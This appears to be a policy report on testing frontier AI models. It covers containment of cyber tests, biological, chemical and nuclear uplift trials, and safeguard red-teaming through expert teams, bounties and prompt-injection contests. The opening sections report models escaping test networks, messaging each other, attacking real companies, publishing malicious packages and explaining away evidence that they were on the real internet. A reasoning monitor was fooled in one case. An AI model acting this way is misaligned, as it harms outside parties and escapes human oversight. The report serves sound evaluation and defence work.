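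Before the test, during training runs in May and June, OpenAI's models had already found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. One team saw signs of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what it meant. The episode also shows the limits of range scores. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet copies of it reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and took private test data. The copies probably benefited from the stronger model's discoveries, which a model working alone on a range would not have.

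Anthropic's four incidents had a simpler cause. An outside partner, which Forkast names as Irregular, built tests that were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake left a connection open. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records. In August, it discovered that it had missed some records, including those of a fourth incident from January. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

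| Tester | Internet access in the test | How the activity came to light |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Allowed on purpose | General security monitoring, after three days |
| OpenAI | Blocked, except through an internal software service | Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's own alert |
| Anthropic | Supposed to be off, left on by mistake | Searches of old records, in one case about seven months later |

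Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in September after finding that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. A better-behaved model would not have attacked, but testers cannot rely on good behaviour for safety, because a test is partly meant to find out how a model behaves. UK AISI (2026) said in October that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

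### Containing a dangerous test

Internet access should be off unless somebody can justify it for a particular test, as is now UK AISI's policy. Testers can copy the tools a model needs onto the closed network beforehand. Before each run, they should try to reach the internet from inside the range, a check that takes minutes and would probably have caught the mistake behind Anthropic's incidents. A breach like OpenAI's is harder to guard against because the models used a previously unknown flaw. Testers should therefore treat any service connecting the range to other systems as a possible exit, even if it exists only to install software, and run high-risk tests without any such service.

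Testers can also simulate everything. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI checked whether it would attack outsiders. The test used a second AI model to invent the computer systems and their responses, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real target. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. This method is good for measuring a model's willingness to attack but poor for measuring whether an attack would work, since no real software is involved.

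Live supervision must be able to block actions as well as record them, and it should judge a model by its actions rather than its explanations. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its past incidents, one type that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Since automated tests often run at night and over weekends, someone with the authority to stop them must be on call.

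Before a run starts, testers should write down which events will end it. These should include contact with any address outside an approved list and any attempt to create an account or message a person. The model also needs a permitted way to give up. One of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task, and OpenAI's models kept working for days on tasks that may have had no solution. Large computing budgets reveal more of a model's ability but also give it longer to find a way out of the test environment, so the highest budgets belong in the most tightly sealed environments.

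Clear instructions about what is off limits help with some models. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 stopped only when there was unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, so instructions cannot replace a closed network.

If a model gets out, the people it affected need to know quickly. Before publishing its report on 4 August, UK AISI alerted GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the model had left behind and notify users. A tester can do this only if it has kept full records of the model's traffic. It should also agree with the developer beforehand on who contacts victims and who pays for any damage, because the summer's incidents left questions of liability open, as The Record noted. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run its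 unreleased models without safeguards against hacking, so a tester with weak containment may lose access.

Telling a company that a model attacked it is harder when the testing is classified, because the notice may reveal the test. An agency could leave out the model's name and still pass on the time of the attack, the systems affected and the repairs needed. It should settle that procedure before testing starts, because after an embarrassing incident people may want to hide what happened.

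## Testing for biological, chemical and nuclear risks

Testers can let a model take over a practice network and rebuild the network afterwards, but they cannot have someone make a pathogen, a nerve agent or a bomb to see whether the model's instructions work. They have to use substitute tests, and each leaves out some of what makes a real weapon difficult to build.

Testers want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this comparison as the central question for any test of dangerous abilities.

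### Stand-ins for the real task

The easiest proxy test to run is a set of questions written by specialists. It takes hours, so it fits into even a short period of access. In April 2026 the private evaluator SecureBio had eight days of access to an unreleased model whose biological filters the developer had turned off. The model beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's question sets.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, found that many benchmark tasks no longer help to distinguish between models. Some difficult tasks still do, and recent gains are concentrated in them. Researchers think these tasks also matter most for real risks, so testers should report results on the hardest questions separately instead of averaging them with results on questions that every model gets right.

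Planning and design tasks come closer to real work. A model, or a person using one, carries out a multi-step project on a computer, and specialists or a program grade the result. In one such test from SecureBio, the model uses biological software to design proteins. The unreleased model also did well on SecureBio's tests of this kind, but SecureBio considered these results less conclusive than the model's question scores.

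The most realistic substitute for testing dangerous work directly is a laboratory trial, in which people do harmless work that requires some of the same skills. A trial can reveal problems that written tests miss, such as a novice contaminating the sample despite having the right instructions.

The choice of stand-in can change the answer a great deal. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, a study published by the data and testing company Scale AI, novices worked entirely on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The largest published laboratory trial found a much smaller effect.

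### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

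Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. Three of the five tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, and finishing all three was the main measure of success. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring genetic material. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

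| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Rate the researchers had planned for | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Rate that experts and forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Grew cells successfully | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) |
| Grew cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |

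The group with AI finished the core tasks at 0.79 times the rate of the other group, but only nine of the 153 people finished them, too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. The difference in cell growth just missed statistical significance in the full comparison but reached it among people who attended nearly every session. The second comparison is weaker evidence because participants partly chose whether to attend, so the groups were no longer purely random.

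Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might not help at all. The upper limit is more useful to a government, because it suggests that the models tested were unlikely to make these users five times as likely to succeed.

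The participants' records help explain why the effect was so much smaller than in tests done on a computer. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and novices could not easily spot these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because much of the work is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

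The trial deserves more trust than most in this field because the researchers registered their main measure before it began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but it had no authority over the design. The researchers lowered the standard for success in the virus task after the trial ended, though before they knew which results came from which group.

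### Why the trial does not settle the question for newer models

Even for the models of mid-2025, the trial could easily have missed an important effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference, according to Hong and colleagues. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, rather than the odds.

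The models have also changed. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Wrong DNA sequences were one of the main things holding the AI group back, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make far fewer such errors. A model that no longer made them could get many more novices past the DNA task, even if it did little to improve their manual skills.

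Users may also get better at using AI. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of the cells might have helped the model diagnose a problem. However, participants who used AI more did not grow cells more successfully, so it is unclear whether encouraging heavier use would have changed the result. Better training or better tools around the model might have. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

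Some differences from a real attack lead the trial to overstate what novices can do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and let participants attempt each task separately. Success at every task would not have shown that a participant could set up a laboratory and complete such a project alone.

The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained scientists, who can tell a good suggestion from a bad one and already have the manual skills. They are a real concern. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI improves trained scientists' dangerous skills.

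Trials of this kind are also too slow to fit into the 30 days of access that Executive Order 14409 allows. This one took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months later, by which time newer models had replaced most of those it tested. A government could instead run trials continuously on released models to learn how well their question scores predict users' success in the laboratory. It could then use an unreleased model's question scores to estimate how much the model would help users. This method would be rough, and it would fail if a new model helped people in a way its predecessors had not, but it is better than assuming that a model that outscores experts gives every user an expert's ability.

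### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers have had to make decisions without waiting for better trials. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards against help with weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit on its main measure. But that result is also consistent with a substantial benefit, so it does not show that the precaution was unnecessary. A company deciding on safeguards has to consider whether the evidence rules out such a benefit, even when scientists have not proved one.

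Anthropic now uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model passes the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, places that model above CB-1 and below CB-2, but "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about the newer model, which still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

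Anthropic had recently revised its definition of the higher threshold in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and leaves out other ways it might help to produce a novel weapon. Changing a threshold less than three weeks before announcing that a model falls below it looks bad, even if the change made no difference. A government tester that relies on a developer's threshold should also ask for the result under the old definition.

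The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, shows how much such decisions rest on judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams used the model on two demanding research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Best feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
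| Working days needed to reproduce the reports without the model, as graders estimated | 15 (8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Participants who called the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 27 of 32 |
| Main weakness | Poor judgement of what is new and which details matter |

The low feasibility scores are the best argument that the model was still below CB-2. The other figures are evidence against this, since they suggest that about three weeks of work took two days with the model. But they are impressions and estimates, which can be unreliable. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more confident over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less confident that it did. Having some expert teams work without the model would give a much firmer answer.

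Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked what result would have shown that it had. The question is important because, without an answer, each model can score a little higher than the last and the company can decide each time that the rise is too small to matter. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release.

#### Which baseline to use

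Another developer reached a more reassuring conclusion about its own model by making a different comparison, with open-weight models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the Beam model's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". The report's evidence includes a trial with human users and an outside evaluation, which found no gain over a comparable open model.

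This need not conflict with Anthropic's judgement about its own models. If a free model already gives a novice substantial help, a new model that gives the same help passes a threshold like CB-1 but adds almost nothing to what is available. Comparing a model with what people can already download is a sensible way to decide whether to delay that particular model, because an attacker would use the free one if the new one were delayed.

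Comparing a new model with the best open one is relevant to a single release, but if everybody makes only that comparison, they can miss a growing danger. Suppose each new model is 5% more helpful than the best open one, and an open model catches up every six months. After three years, open models would be about a third more helpful than at the start, although no developer had ever released one that added more than 5%. To see whether the danger is growing, a government tester should also measure every model against a fixed baseline, such as people with the internet and no AI.

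When a model crosses a risk threshold, the resulting safeguards protect people only if they are working. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, which the company disclosed in its August report. Testers who accept safeguards as the response to a dangerous result should check that those safeguards cover every group of users, including those inside the company.

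### DualChem and the held-back chemistry questions

Chemistry has received less attention than biology, partly because chemicals, unlike diseases, cannot spread from person to person. In a discussion of *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant accepts this difference but argues that the scale of possible harm still makes chemistry important. The two fields also require different skills, so a model's biology score is a poor guide to its ability in chemistry.

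On 28 October 2026 Scale AI published the results of DualChem, the first benchmark from its February 2025 research agreement with the US government's testing center. The center and other government experts advised on the scope and types of question. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions by chemistry experts on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. The questions are not openly about weapons, and each could come from an honest researcher or from somebody with bad intentions, as with a question about how to synthesise a protein.

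Scale tested more than 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it. That is a clear improvement, but the people with AI did no better than an average model working alone. If they were using one of the best models, they must have left much of its ability unused, as some of the novices in the biology trial seem to have done.

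The models also handled risk badly. They often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and then answered it anyway. Their ratings of how dangerous a question was matched the experts' ratings only weakly. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers did not find the pattern one would expect, in which models refuse when the risk is high and the benefit low (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Refusing is not always right, since most people who ask such questions are probably students and chemists. The finding is worrying mainly because it suggests that the models were not weighing risk against benefit at all.

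Scale released a research paper, the overall findings and the models' scores. It held back the test data so that developers could not train on the questions. The center can therefore use DualChem on unreleased models as well.

As with other hidden benchmarks, outsiders cannot check the answer key, and here they also cannot judge whether the questions test anything a weapon-maker would need to know. The Beam report's chemistry test instead uses WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 questions with four possible answers each. Anyone can rerun it, though random guessing would get about 102 questions right.

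Some caution about DualChem is reasonable because Scale sells testing to governments, and one of its executives told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar benchmarks in any other field. But the project published a result that drew on government expertise in the same autumn that the center was reported to have stopped publishing its own research. Governments that struggle to publish could use this arrangement more often if someone outside the company checks a sample of the questions.

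### Nuclear secrecy and a filter for nuclear queries

Nuclear weapons differ from biological and chemical weapons because US law controls the knowledge itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons secret unless the government declassifies it, and the government holds that this applies even to information a private person worked out independently.

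Testers need security clearances to ask realistic questions about weapon design, and even to grade the answers. If a model gives ten different answers and an official marks one of them correct, the mark reveals a secret. Even a published score could help someone who kept the model's answers.

In the United States this work falls to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Its staff began testing Anthropic's models in a secure environment in April 2024. They have not published what the models could do. But after about a year, the work produced something that the company could use without seeing the secrets behind it, as Anthropic explained in August 2025:

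1. From their tests, NNSA staff drew up a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy.
2. They wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed them to share it with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.
4. The company generated artificial conversations, some worrying and some harmless, so that it did not have to show the government its customers' private ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put their number at more than 300.
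5. NNSA staff checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic adjusted it and repeated the process.

The method works because recognising a dangerous question takes much less secret knowledge than answering it. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Together, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were worrying, so if there were 300 in all, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that flags none of 80 harmless conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%.

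That uncertainty matters because worrying conversations are very rare in real use. If there were 100 worrying conversations and a million harmless ones that mentioned nuclear subjects, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would flag about 95 worrying conversations and 10,000 harmless ones. A test of that classifier with 80 harmless conversations would produce no false alarms nearly half the time.

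The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of its real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's testers, who had been sending deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that it was running. This is encouraging, but the testers were not trying to evade the classifier, and a real weapon-maker might use words that are not on the list.

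The classifier flags worrying conversations for Anthropic but does not evaluate Claude's capabilities. Only the NNSA and those it has told know whether Claude's answers would help to build a weapon.

### How far outsiders can check each field

| Field | What outsiders can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | The design, analysis and results of Hong and colleagues' trial | Private question sets and developers' exercises with expert teams |
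| Chemistry | DualChem's scores and all of WMDP-Chem | DualChem's questions and answer key |
| Nuclear | How Anthropic and the NNSA built the filter, and its error rates in one test | Whether any model gives correct help with weapon design |

Biological testing is the most open to outside checking. The trial's materials are harmless, so any university with a suitable laboratory and the money to pay a few hundred volunteers could repeat it with a newer model. Chemical testing could become more open if Scale let a few independent chemists inspect DualChem under a non-disclosure agreement, or ran the questions in a secure enclave for other evaluators.

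Publication can't be used to check tests of what a model knows about nuclear weapons, so another group of people with clearances has to check them. A second American weapons laboratory could do this, but it would answer to the same department. Britain is more independent. It has its own weapons scientists and already exchanges secret information about nuclear weapons with the United States under a 1958 agreement. If British specialists tested the same model with their own questions and reached the same conclusion, outsiders would have a good reason to believe it without seeing the questions.

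## Testing safeguards with closed teams and open competitions

A model that can produce instructions for making a nerve agent may still be safe to release if its safeguards reliably keep users from getting them. To check whether they do, testers need the version the public will use, with the same filters, monitoring and account checks.

A test result can go out of date quickly, because many safeguards are separate programs that the developer can change without retraining the model. In spring 2026, UK AISI spent six hours finding a way past the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The published result therefore describes safeguards that customers never used.

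A model with reduced safeguards is still useful as a baseline. If a tester gets the public version to answer a question about a pathogen, comparing that answer with the reduced-safeguard model's answer shows whether the tester obtained all the detail the model can provide or only a vague summary.

### Measuring the strength of safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Testers can describe a jailbreak without revealing the method by reporting how much effort it took to find, how often it works and how many kinds of request it covers.

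The AI Security Institute compared the effort needed to jailbreak two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a flaw that was already public. The second model took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. That is real progress, but biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the leader of the institute's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biology and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. A claim that safeguards have improved is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the subject.

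The hours experts spend may also become a poor measure, because AISI has since announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers should report computing costs as well as hours.

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its trends report, so a rule against releasing models with known jailbreaks would have blocked them all. The security company Penligent reports that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests on GPT-5.6 up to its launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive inside access. OpenAI had used over 700,000 processor-hours to search for jailbreaks automatically, equivalent to 80 years on one chip. It released the model and promised to reproduce, fix and retest reported jailbreaks.

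A more practical standard would set a minimum effort that safeguards must withstand. For example, it could require that an expert with an ordinary account be unable to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours. Officials would have to choose the number of hours before the test, as with any other threshold.

On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A high refusal rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attacker can keep using the methods that worked in the other 8.5% unless another safeguard stops them. OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which helps stop old flaws from returning but gives little information about new ones.

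### Closed expert teams

In 2025, British and American government testers spent months attacking the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes, models with guardrails removed, its internal rules on misuse, and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The team sent more than a dozen detailed reports and attacked again after each round of fixes.

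This access lets testers find flaws faster than a criminal could, so their times understate the effort a real attack would take. Towards the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated methods and, while developing an attack, set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned. A good report would therefore give two results, one with inside help and one from an ordinary account with bans switched on.

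CAISI tested a different kind of safeguard, the protections that keep outsiders from taking control of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI had early access but attacked the product after release, and found two new flaws. The team first thought attackers could not use them, but after more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

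Some flaws take much longer to repair. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company redesigned part of its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have left similar flaws open. Before release, Anthropic had given both government teams several versions of its filters, along with the filters' live scores for how suspicious each message was. It concluded that long collaborations uncover more complex flaws than single tests do.

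A long collaboration also makes the testers less independent. UK AISI says its safeguard work is meant both to inform governments and to help developers strengthen their systems. A team that has spent four months helping a company with its safeguards is partly judging its own work when it reports an improvement. A second team that did not help with the safeguards should run the last test before release.

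### Invitation-only bounties

A bounty, or reward for finding a flaw, lets a developer draw on many more attackers than it could employ and pay only those who succeed. In an early program described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000, but nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. That version of the safeguards refused too many harmless requests to be practical, which probably made it harder to break than a usable one.

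OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025, for ChatGPT Agent, then ran others for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several different jailbreaks. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The increase is weak evidence that flaws have become harder to find, because a company may also raise a reward to attract better applicants.

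OpenAI's first two bounties covered products already on sale (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025; *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025), so the results came too late to affect the decision to release those products. Anthropic ran a bounty in May 2025 on safeguards it had not yet released, according to a summary by Plushcap. The company explained in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it limited the program to invited people so it could respond to their reports promptly.

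Invitations also let a company check applicants before encouraging them to extract dangerous answers. Participants give up the right to discuss their work, so outsiders depend on the company to disclose whether anyone succeeded. The nondisclosure agreement for GPT-5.5 covered prompts, outputs, findings and communications, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*.

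### Open competitions

Open contests became widely known in 2023, when visitors to the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas attacked chatbots from several companies. Later contests were much larger and tested AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions.

Gray Swan ran an open competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with support from UK AISI and several developers. Nearly 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated situations, such as a medical clerk that must not reveal another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more than 62,000 successful attempts and $171,800 in prizes. Some of the models were unreleased, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges gave the first verdicts, and government experts were available for appeals.

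The first round of a successor contest, held in late 2025, tested whether attackers could hijack agents through material the agents read, such as an email or a web page, without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people, who competed for $40,000. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. Even so, at the contest's rate, 1,000 such attacks on agents running the safest model would succeed about five times.

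About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest. The second contest used different tasks and required attackers to hide what they had done, so the similar rates don't mean that agents had failed to improve. It is more worrying that attackers kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate throughout the second contest, because the rate should have fallen if they had been running out of flaws.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests are valuable because attackers adapt to each model, whereas a fixed benchmark repeats old attacks. Gray Swan has held further rounds in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public bounty, sponsored by several developers, that goes beyond simulations to agents in actual products.

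### What each arrangement finds and costs

The table compares the three arrangements using the examples above. The cost figures cover only rewards, not staff, computing or the work of judging entries.

| | Closed expert team | Invitation-only bounty | Open competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | A small team | 183 in Anthropic's early program | 464 and nearly 2,000 in Gray Swan's contests |
| Expertise | High, with inside knowledge | Screened for relevant experience | Mixed, with a few very skilled people |
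| Secrecy | Developer and government see the details | Participants sign non-disclosure agreements | Overall results public, most attacks withheld |
| Cost per flaw | Not published; mostly salaries | Up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | About $3 to $5 in prizes per successful attack |

The contests' low cost per success is misleading because many successes exploit the same weakness. In the successor contest, one person wrote 63 winning entries that were close variants of a single attack. A contest is therefore partly a way to find a few unusually able attackers whom a government might never have thought to hire.

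For serious flaws, a closed team may be cheaper than a bounty. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time costs $1,400, far less than OpenAI's top reward. But that excludes the cost of keeping a skilled team between tests and of the developer's own engineers. A closed team may also miss flaws that only someone with a different background would think of.

Anthropic's results are weak evidence that a crowd does better than an invited group. In February 2025 the company opened a revised version of its safeguards to public testing for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The invited group had faced different safeguards and questions. Even if the safeguards had been equally strong and the groups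 equally skilled, the invited group would have had about a 44% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, at the public group's rate of one per 3,700 hours.

A government with a limited budget should probably use a closed team before release and a contest afterwards, with a bounty for subjects too dangerous to open to the general public. It should not approve a model based on a contest alone, because participants choose what to attack and may neglect the most important subject.

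### Why open competitions do not suit secret capabilities

Contestants can attack safeguards without learning anything dangerous if the organisers choose harmless substitutes. In Gray Swan's contests, an agent might reveal an invented medical record or misuse a simulated tool. A program can check many of the results, and contestants often need only the public version of a model.

A contest to measure what a model knows about weapons would require giving thousands of strangers a model with reduced safeguards. The scoring could also reveal which answers are right, as with secret nuclear questions. Anthropic's public test carried some of this risk, because successful participants got detailed answers about chemical weapons and an automated grader confirmed when an answer was detailed enough. The company pointed out that a criminal would normally have to follow the instructions to test them.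 Future contests could use questions about harmless chemicals that the filters treat as forbidden during the test.

### When a flaw spreads before it is fixed

Every successful contestant knows about a flaw before the developer can repair it, and may tell friends or post it online. The same attack may also work on other companies' models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 situations and on nine models.

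The organisers therefore withheld most of the attacks. They published 95 that had worked on an open-weight model but on none of the closed models they tried. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while UK AISI and CAISI received everything. This arrangement protects the developers' secrets, but a developer may not learn that an attack on a competitor's model also works on its own. The two government testers could use the full collection to find such attacks and warn every company affected.

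Organisers could also withhold part of each prize until the developer has fixed the flaw or an agreed time has passed, which would give winners a reason to keep quiet. The secrecy has to end, however, or a developer could avoid embarrassment by never fixing the flaw. For open-weight models, a fix protects only the people who download the new version.

Journalists face the same problem. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, reports that UK AISI's red team got an AI system to give instructions for making a lethal mixture. The newspaper agreed not to name the system, so readers learned that the danger was real but could not avoid the product or put pressure on its developer.

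### Legal protection for outside testers

Testers outside any official program find many flaws in AI models. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers' terms of service discourage such work. Someone who tests whether a model gives dangerous answers may be breaking the company's rules, and can lose their account or face a lawsuit. Companies' own access programs are a poor substitute because the company chooses who can evaluate its models.

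The paper proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Developers would also agree not to suspend these testers' accounts, since testers cannot work without them. Independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies.

The main objection is that criminals would also claim to be researchers. This is a serious concern because UK AISI's work with OpenAI suggests that banning suspicious accounts is among the more effective safeguards. A developer could reduce the risk by having testers register the accounts they will use and the subjects they will test, and by keeping its monitoring on. Researchers testing an agent with invented data could receive protection almost automatically, but anyone seeking instructions for a weapon should need approval first. A developer's promise of protection cannot bind prosecutors or other companies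 whose systems a tester might damage, so full protection would require legislation.

### A shared channel for reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) added proposals for a standard report form, programs that accept many kinds of flaw, and a center to pass reports to everyone affected. A strong argument for such a center is that attacks transfer between models, so a tester who finds one flaw may otherwise have to contact a dozen companies, each with its own rules.

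A central store of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target for hackers, and companies may hesitate to let competitors learn about their weaknesses. The store might also fill up with trivial reports. The center could keep the full attack only until it has checked which models are vulnerable, then send each developer only what it needs.

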